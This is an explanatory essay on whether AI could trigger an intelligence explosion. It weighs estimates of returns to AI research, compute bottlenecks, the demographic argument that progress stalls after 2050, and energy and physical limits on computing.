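Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is possible to estimate. In Charles Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a percentage rate of δL^λ/A^β. While that rate is steady, the extra progress from more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

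The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Many papers call it r, but it differs from the power r in the growth equation, which is 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether full automation would make progress accelerate.

For AI software, efficiency usually means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. Research effort is a weighted average of researchers, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers, with weights that depend on what the company spends on each. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They therefore assume that effort also triples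 every year, which puts the ratio at 1, exactly on the border.

The ratio is very sensitive to the growth in efficiency. Other researchers' estimates of that growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, when they count every kind of software improvement. If effort triples, these estimates give ratios of 0.4 and 2.1.

Other estimates cover longer periods and several fields of AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports a range from the research group Epoch AI. It also reports an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, who tried to separate the effect of thinking from that of computing. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields.

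| Estimate | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, several fields | none given | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none given |

The last range for the subfields combines three 90 percent intervals: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third lies entirely above 1. The central estimates lean towards acceleration, but the data are also consistent with AI progress slowing down after full automation.

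The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If they are right, Chan and colleagues calculate, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling would take 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The speed in this example is less certain than the direction. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Jones assumed that duplicated work would keep λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes nearly four years, which would leave much more time to react.

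All these estimates could be too high, because they come from years when computing was growing very fast. Some of the best ideas help mainly at large scale, so an analyst may credit researchers with progress that came from more chips. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the computing available for training. But the estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who have published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

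### Do experiments need more chips?

The software loop would have plenty of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a person's day of work. If AI became as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. But most of them would soon need the same chips to test their ideas.

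Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing. Suppose labour and computing count equally, and a company gets a thousand times as much labour with the same chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effort less than doubles, and would still less than double however much labour it added.

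Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' use of researchers and computing changed with the relative prices of the two. The result depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if they must. More efficient algorithms don't remove the obstacle, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and full-size training runs by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

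No one yet knows whether experiments must keep growing. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have reason to test at scale. But they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and millions of AIs doing research might find better ways to do it. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. This shows that experiments are valuable, but they may still be replaceable, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to economize.

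The best test would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

### Software, chip design and chip production

A shortage of computing power would matter less if AI could also increase the supply. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other programs. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

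They expect AI to take over the loops in that order because software work is entirely digital and AI companies know it best. The table gives their subjective odds that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds that this loop accelerates alone | Odds together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 50% |
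| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into factories and make enough chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

Returns are highest in hardware, where the delays are also longest. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing that a dollar buys. This agrees with the ratio from Thorstad's chip example, but the inputs included equipment as well as people, so doubling only the thinking would produce a smaller gain. If robots could build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs, doubling their number would double their output, even if the technology never improved.

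If the software loop fails, an intelligence explosion could therefore still happen, but it would probably be much slower. Some software work also avoids the three-month delay, because developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. It is unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. At Anthropic, its share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A better measure of automation is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal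 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

AI can also now complete research tasks that take a person hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. On METR's time-horizon measure, the length of task that models can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues, models will complete projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. But the measure can exaggerate small gains in reliability, so a shorter doubling time does not prove that research itself is accelerating.

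AI systems show signs of progress in judgment as well as coding. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Another team's automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

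Measured speed-ups vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues collect these results:

| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Experiment with experienced open-source programmers, early 2025 | Slower |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive, by their own estimate |
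| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |

Lines of code are the weakest evidence, because AI can write long programs that do no more than short ones. The staff estimates are more relevant but probably too high. In the 2025 experiment, the programmers worked more slowly with AI, though the models were much weaker then.

### Faster coding and faster progress

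Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not make AI progress four times faster. Their salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, and much of the rest is computing. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending is a rough guide to its elasticity. Quadrupling the researchers' work would then raise total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

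Cunningham and colleagues turn this distinction into a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they take to be 1. The second is the response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is the proportional gain in research effort from each point, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

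Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. If research effort rose only 1.6-fold, the gain was about 3 percent per point. Both rates are below the threshold, so on these figures AI was not yet driving its own acceleration.

The margin is less secure than it looks. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure but still above the 3 percent one. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and the newest models may contribute much more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

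A burst of faster progress could also be temporary. AI is most useful for work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster on a given chip. If that code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. Progress would then slow again unless AI also got better at the rest of the research.

The clearest sign of a loop that was speeding up would be efficiency growing faster than extra staff and chips could explain, by a margin that widened with each generation of models. A single jump in pace would not be enough, because automating a fixed set of tasks also produces one. Companies could test more directly whether newer models speed up research by randomly giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring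 AI companies to report such indicators. One of the most useful would be how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and there is no public data on the last of these.

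## What is the argument that a singularity cannot happen after 2050?

People still do most of the research that improves AI, and within a few decades the world may have fewer people each year. The 2050 claim turns this into a deadline. As a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Technology can keep accelerating only while the inputs to research keep growing.
2. The most important input is the number of researchers, which will stop growing around the middle of this century.
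3. Good ideas get harder to find, so progress stalls once the number of researchers stops growing.
4. Therefore, if no singularity has happened by then, none ever will.

The argument has no standard statement, and nobody well known seems to have defended all of it. The closest wording is in *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay compares Yudkowsky's three schools with a "control group" of people who expect no singularity. In the milder of the control group's two scenarios, exponential growth ends and birth rates drop everywhere, causing "permanent stagnation". From 2050, humanity either dies out over thousands of years or settles at about 2.1 children per woman and stays rich, but never improves its technology again. The essay invents this scenario for comparison and rejects it because of the progress AI has since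 made. One reader replied that no singularity had happened yet, so it was too early to say who was right.

*Dueling Lines*, a post on the forum The Motte, makes a similar argument without the date. Human-level AI will need huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which the author thinks only a rich world with open trade can supply. If aging populations break up world trade first, no country will be able to build it. If human-level AI comes first, it will replace the missing workers, and the decline in population will hardly matter. The author cannot tell which will happen first, and suggests that a breakup of trade could delay human-level AI beyond this century, which is a weaker claim than that it would never be built.

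Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run trends in history, argues in remarks published by HSE University that acceleration naturally gives way to deceleration, in technology as in other things. His clearest example is world population, which once seemed to be heading for infinity.

### The formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. If t is the year and N is the number of people, their formula is:

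N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, November 13, 2026, so N becomes infinite on that day. In 1960 that date was 66.87 years away. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. In 2020 the date was 6.87 years away, and the same steps give 26.6 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
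|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

This is singular growth. The number of people added each year is roughly proportional to the square of the population, as in the growth equation with r = 2, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 percent over two millennia.

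Von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to how fast the population was growing. He did not really expect an infinite number of people, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He and his colleagues wanted governments to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. In most of the world, the average family has since shrunk to that size or smaller.

The world population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions until the mid-1990s, although the growth pattern behind the formula had broken down long before. Umpleby's list includes a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, faster than the formula predicted,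 so the population built up a lead. Growth then slowed to about 1 percent by 2020, while the formula predicted that it would keep rising.

### Alexander's cancelled singularity

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960* (2019) explains both why the model fit and why it failed. For most of history, people had as many children as the land could feed, so better farming led to more people. Since everyone has some chance of inventing something, more people also led to better farming. In Alexander's simplified example, the population is 100 million in AD 1 and takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, which makes it infinite by AD 2000. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computers has the same form, with much shorter intervals.

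This loop had to slow eventually, because a population cannot do much more than double in a generation, however much food it has. It actually slowed because, during the twentieth century, people began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors by increasing the population.

Alexander thinks the economy followed the same path. The world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for thousands of years, on a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. If he is right, the long acceleration that Kurzweil extrapolates depended on a growing population and has already ended. On this view, even the Industrial Revolution fit the trend. Output grew about as fast as the old pattern implied, but it had begun to outpace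 the birth rate, so people got richer instead of more numerous.

He calls all this very speculative, and some of it depends on judging heavily processed graphs by eye. Also, nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so economic historians estimate it largely from population. A graph of ancient output will therefore look much like a graph of ancient population, whether or not one caused the other.

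Machines took over a lot of human work after 1800, but they did not restore the loop, because "tractors can't invent things". Alexander thinks AI might restore it. If a society could turn money into AI researchers, their research would produce more money, which would pay for more AI researchers. Growth could then speed up again until it hit some other bottleneck, even if the AIs were not much smarter than people. Alexander therefore explains both why the singularity stopped approaching and how it could start approaching again, and he gives no date after which that becomes impossible.

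### When will the population peak?

The United Nations expects the world population to keep growing well past 2050. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports a projected rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. These figures come from the UN's 2024 revision, which it still listed as its flagship population report in 2026. If they are right, the 2050 claim puts the peak about 35 years too early.

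The peak could come earlier, because births have fallen faster than the UN expected. The UN's population projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade before. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* gives the world's fertility rate as 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the replacement rate, which keeps a population constant in the long run. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below that rate, because many young people have yet to have children.

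In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde says he believes the world first fell below replacement fertility in 2023. He predicts in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming* that anyone now aged 55 or younger will probably live to see the world's population shrink, which suggests a peak around the middle of the century or soon after. Researchers cited in DW's *World population to decrease from 2064, researchers say* expected the decline to start in 2064. Resilience's *Peak Population Projections* (2024) gives the earliest dates, 2042 and even 2033, by extending recent trends with simple curves. It calls this method embarrassingly crude but argues that the results show a peak before 2050 is not outlandish.

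A new paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick gives reasons to think the decline in fertility will last. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract. They studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that downward trends specific to each country now drive the decline. 219 of the trends are negative, and none is leveling off. They suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy, and they see nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back up to 2.1. Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, reprints their conclusion, which guesses that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia and might hold near 1.5 in northern Europe. They add that AI, or a change in the makeup of the population, could alter all of this.

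The argument must also show that a shrinking population would mean fewer researchers. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the number of researchers can still grow if the share of people who do research rises slightly faster. Doubling that share would make up for about seventy years of decline. But the number of researchers might also peak before the population does. Hanson points out that younger people innovate more and that there will be fewer of them. He also expects less innovation from Africa, the last region with high fertility, though this could change as African countries get richer. The number of human researchers could therefore peak around 2050, but this is far from certain.

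### What happens to growth when the population shrinks?

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) adds a shrinking population to the kind of research equation he published in 1995. In the simplest case, ideas get no harder to find and technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when the population begins to fall by 1 percent a year. Technology then grows by about 0.99 percent the next year, 0.98 percent the year after, and so on. The remaining growth adds up to a finite amount, so technology can never exceed e^(g/η) times its starting level, where g is the initial growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. In this example, the limit is e¹, or about 2.7 times the starting level.

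Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. Geruso and Spears (2023) describe a similar future, in which the population shrinks for a few centuries until only a few million people are left. They want people who study risks to humanity's long-term future to take this possibility as seriously as sudden disasters.

When ideas also get harder to find, the ceiling is lower. With λ and β as before (the benefit of extra researchers and the rate at which ideas get harder to find), technology levels off at this multiple of its starting level:

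(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

The table gives the ceiling when technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, with the time it takes to get halfway there in brackets. The positive values of β come from case studies that Jones cites.

| Population shrinks by | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.75, β = 2 | λ = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.6 times (49 years) | 1.9 times (73 years) | 2.7 times (97 years) |
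| 0.5% a year | 1.9 times (86 years) | 2.5 times (133 years) | 7.4 times (252 years) |

(Jones gives the times in the lower row alongside the ceilings in the upper one, but his formula produces shorter times when the population shrinks by 1 percent a year.)

In every case, progress continues for decades after the population peaks, and it slows so gradually that the peak year would look much like the year before. The ceiling also exists only because the population shrinks. The 2050 claim is that progress stalls once the number of researchers stops growing, but in this model a constant number of researchers would eventually push technology past any level, though more and more slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would take about 230 years to double, compared with 70 years at a steady 1 percent growth rate, and nearly 1,900 years to double again.

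Jones does find a point of no return for policy. A government that subsidized children early enough could put the world on a path where both population and living standards grew forever. If it waited until technology was growing by less than about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy would end in an Empty Planet. By then the world would have so much knowledge for each person that an extra child's ideas would add too little to justify the cost. When ideas get harder to find, as in the first two columns of the table, growth takes roughly 120 to 240 years to slow from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so even this deadline would come long after 2050.

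Jones writes that his results are not a forecast. AI might make people so much better at producing ideas that living standards keep rising while the population falls. Medicine might bring death rates close to zero, or groups with large families might come to dominate. He also leaves out the possibility that people gradually lose knowledge, as some past civilizations did, which would make living standards fall instead of leveling off.

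### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has come closest to putting a date on the end of progress. He told Nothing Human, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, that his reasoning follows from standard growth theory and that well-respected economists had noticed the same thing. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, apparently from 2023, he assumes that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In his scenario, the economy grows for about thirty years, until the population peaks, and then shrinks forever. He measures the remaining innovation in years of growth at the familiar pace.

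Suppose the economy doubles every D years before the peak and halves every H years after it. If its output at the peak is 1 unit a year, everything it produces from then on adds up to H/ln 2 units. If it had kept growing instead, it would have produced (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) units in T years. The two totals are equal when:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses 23.9 years for D, because the economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If H is 60, then H/D is 2.51, the base-2 logarithm of 3.51 is 1.81, and T is 43.3 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73.3 years' worth of innovation.

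| Births per woman | Halving time (H) | Innovation after the peak | Total still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 years' worth |

(Hanson gives 1.68 births in the last case, but with a replacement rate of 2.1 and generations of 30 years, a halving time of 120 years corresponds to about 1.77.)

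The economy would peak in about 2053, close to the date in the 2050 claim. But in the middle case, 43 of the remaining 73 years' worth of innovation would come after the peak. By about 2113, 60 years after the peak, the world would have produced 58 years' worth, with 15 still to come. The 73 years therefore don't set a deadline in 2050 or 2097, because the last of the innovation would take centuries to arrive.

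The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that innovation falls in proportion to the economy. With λ at 0.75, for example, half as many researchers still make 59 percent as much progress. Some readers of Overcoming Bias objected that better institutions could get more innovation out of fewer people. Another pointed out that innovation would continue, though more slowly, so each generation would be better off than the last. In Jones's model, however, the gains eventually become too small to notice.

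Hanson himself calls this a pause. In the Overcoming Bias post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the economy to decline for several centuries, starting in about forty years. He expects the population to recover after that, as groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, come to make up most of it. He thinks these groups may discard many of today's values and inventions, so progress might restart from a lower level. If progress restarts, people will have another chance to build human-level AI.

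He also makes an exception for a world that develops cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too far. Machines would then replace the missing people, and the economy and innovation could keep growing. When he made the estimate, he thought reaching human-level AI in time would be quite a challenge.

It is unclear whether Hanson still thinks so. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues against pausing AI and describes AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit many of its values. A reader commented that Hanson used to think human-level AI was decades if not centuries away, and asked why he had changed his mind. A reply that appears to be Hanson's reads only, "I said nothing about timescales here." He neither repeats nor withdraws the argument about population in the post.

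### Impossible, improbable or delayed

For a singularity to start with AI, people must learn enough to build an AI that can take over the research. They could do that even while technological progress was slowing down, so technology does not need to accelerate beforehand. The 2050 argument leaves out this possibility when it concludes from a stall in progress that a singularity can never happen.

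Jones's equation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that technology is growing by 1 percent a year when the population peaks, that λ is 1 and β is 3, and that building such an AI requires technology to reach some multiple of its level at the peak. The table gives the number of years needed to reach each multiple.

| Level needed | Growth stays at 1% | Number of researchers stays constant | Number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year |
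|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1.3 times | 26 | 40 | 51 |
| 1.5 times | 41 | 79 | 157 |
| 1.6 times | 47 | 103 | never |

If the goal is close, a shrinking population hardly matters. If it is somewhat further off, the shrinking population delays it by decades or by more than a century. A singularity becomes impossible only if the goal lies above the ceiling, and nobody knows where human-level AI belongs in the first column. Because the goal might be above the ceiling, a shrinking population makes a late singularity less probable, but we can't conclude that one will never happen.

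Even the "never" in the table depends on the population continuing to shrink. In the LessWrong essay's second scenario, taken from the writer Anatoly Karlin, people with a strong inherited wish for children come to outnumber everyone else and cause a baby boom that lasts for centuries. Technology stagnates for most of that time, and then a much larger population makes a second attempt at AI. Much of the scenario relies on dubious claims about the inheritance of intelligence. But Hanson and Jones make the same basic point about family size, and it means that a decline of several centuries need not be permanent.

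### When machines do the research

If machines can do research, the premise about the number of researchers fails, because companies can build more machines while the human population shrinks. Suppose AI does 1 percent of the world's research when the number of human researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year, and the amount of research AI does grows by 10 percent a year. Total research falls for about 22 years, to 87 percent of its original level. It returns to its original level after about 36 years, and AI does half of the research after 44. Growth of 10 percent a year is very slow for AI, since the supply of AI chips has recently been more than tripling every year.

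This does not require a runaway. In Jones's model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows by about 3.3 percent a year when research effort grows by 10 percent. Ideas can therefore get harder to find quite quickly, as Jones and Thorstad both argue, without technology stalling. If λ is greater than β for AI software, AI progress would speed up even with a fixed supply of chips, so the premise that acceleration needs growing inputs would also be false.

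Jones, Hanson, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick all take a shrinking population seriously, but they also say that AI could change the outcome. The 2050 claim leaves out this exception, even though a singularity is the event most likely to make it apply. Defending the claim requires showing that AI will not take over enough research before the number of human researchers falls, and demographic evidence is not enough to show that.

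The evidence from 2026 points the other way. According to Anthropic's figures, AI already completes about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. In *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds it an amazing coincidence that machines are becoming capable just as humanity stops replacing itself. Fernández-Villaverde ended a lecture by saying that fertility and deep learning are the only two important things in life right now.

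Full automation may still take a long time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts of human-level AI got longer early in the year and then suddenly shorter, but he still gives four reasons why it might be far off. A shrinking population would slow research the most if AI became very good at carrying it out but never learned to choose which problems to work on. Human judgment would then limit the pace of research, and there would be fewer people to provide it every year. But AI would free researchers from most of their other work. If they now spend a tenth of their time choosing problems and could spend all of it doing so, the world could lose nine-tenths of its researchers and still have as much of their judgment as it has today. At a decline of 1 percent a year, that would take about 230 years.

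## Do limits on chips, energy and physics set a deadline?

The 2050 claim assumes that technology accelerates only while its inputs grow, and computing power is one of those inputs. Physics limits how much computing can be done with a joule of energy. Money, electricity and factories limit how fast companies can add computing power. The physical limits are too distant, or too easy to work around, to rule out a singularity after 2050. The economic limits will probably slow AI progress within a few years, which makes a singularity after 2050 less likely but not impossible.

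### The least heat a computer can release

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. If it gives 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. That lost information ends up as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. The least heat per erased bit is:

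E = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a figure of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation on Nvidia's H100, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. Much of the energy is used to move data. Fetching a single bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

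Ho and colleagues then estimated how much more efficient conventional chips could get. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and each operation switches dozens to thousands of transistors and charges the wires between them. In their central estimate, efficiency can rise about 200-fold from the H100's level. One operation would still use as much energy as Landauer's minimum for erasing a million bits, so the energy needed for reliability and wiring would stop progress long before Landauer's limit did.

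This estimate gives the 2050 claim its best support from physics. The efficiency of graphics chips, the kind that AI uses, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain from 2023 would take 21 years, until about 2044. The uncertainty is large, since one standard deviation either way gives a gain of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, which would be reached between 2037 and 2050. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) forecast that the trend would reach Landauer's limit itself within 15 to 60 years.

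But only the improvement in computing per joule would end in 2044, and only for one kind of chip. Companies could still build more chips and power stations and write better software. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, software alone would provide another 200-fold gain in five years.

### Reversible computing

Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits. These computers keep enough information to work out the inputs from the outputs, so they can run a calculation backwards and recover much of the energy.

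Reversible circuits can save far more energy than Landauer's minimum, which is a tiny part of a chip's heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing these circuits, explains why. An ordinary gate holds a bit as electric charge, with about a million times Landauer's energy, and loses all of that energy as heat when it erases the bit. The charge can flow back to the supply only if the circuit undoes the calculation, which a reversible circuit can do. However, the extra wiring and steps this requires use up some of the saving.

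A reversible computer also gives off less heat the more slowly it runs. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that this suits AI because AI divides its work among many processors. If heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, ten chips running at a tenth of the speed do the same work using a tenth of the energy.

Replacing one chip with ten slower ones requires buying nine more chips. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, the switch would save $2,700 on electricity and add $270,000 to the purchase price. Reversible computing would make sense for AI if chips became far cheaper or electricity far scarcer.

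The hardware is also at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025, Ice River, a test chip from the startup Vaire Computing, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Conventional chips usually improve by that much in about a year and a half.

### Does heat rule out a fast takeoff?

The LessWrong essay with the stagnation scenario also argues that Landauer's limit rules out a fast takeoff. On this view, an AI cannot become orders of magnitude more intelligent within minutes or weeks, because it would need far more computing and therefore far more energy, which takes years to obtain in the physical world. Reversible and quantum computers could escape the limit, but the essay considers them unlikely to be practical before 2100.

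One reader replied that the limits set by fundamental physics are too high to rule out anything of interest. In theory, a kilogram of matter can perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and the mass of the Earth about 3 × 10⁷⁵. The best computers at the time performed about 10¹⁸, which is 57 orders of magnitude below the figure for the Earth. A gain of only 20 orders of magnitude would still transform the economy, politics and AI research. The reader also asked why an intelligence explosion should not count as one if it took a week instead of a day.

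The writer answered that these figures apply to quantum computers, and that the limit for ordinary ones is about 35 orders of magnitude lower, which would still leave 22 orders of magnitude for improvement. Neither number is much use, because both assume that the whole Earth becomes a computer. The gain an AI could get from the electricity it already has is more relevant. Better conventional chips might provide a 200-fold gain, but engineers would need years to design and make them. The writer is therefore right that hardware will not improve a thousandfold in a week, but the main reason is this development time rather than heat.

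The argument also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of intelligence. The writer relied on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing used to train it. Other readers objected that these laws describe one method of training, and that an AI might find a method that gets better performance from the same computing. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but not the number of bits a machine must erase to produce a good idea.

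Even if the writer is right about heat, the argument does not support a deadline. The writer thinks a slow singularity has already begun and will continue until the end of the century.

### Costs that rise faster than intelligence

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, another essay on LessWrong, combines the energy limit with diminishing returns. It gives 90 percent odds that reversible computing stays impractical, so that every operation requires a minimum amount of energy, and 80 percent odds that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Getting an answer in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because work never divides perfectly among processors and faster processors waste more power. Improvements in algorithms must also reach a limit eventually. An AI that runs on one kilowatt might then need ten kilowatts to become slightly more intelligent.

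If the two assumptions are independent, the author's odds imply a 72 percent chance that both hold. But as one reader pointed out, the assumptions imply only that growth stops somewhere, possibly far above the human level. Ten doublings beyond human intelligence would be a 1,024-fold gain, which that reader would call a singularity.

Another reader argued that intelligence needs little energy, since a human brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, or roughly $300 worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The author objected that this leaves out evolution, which took millions of years to produce the 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The reader answered that copying those 700 megabytes takes almost no energy.

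Both are partly right. The brain proves that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, but it doesn't prove that engineers can find the design cheaply, or that minds far above the human level would need so little power. Engineers also don't need to match the brain's efficiency. A computer 10,000 times less efficient would draw about 200 kilowatts and cost $20 an hour to run, which is less than many companies pay their researchers.

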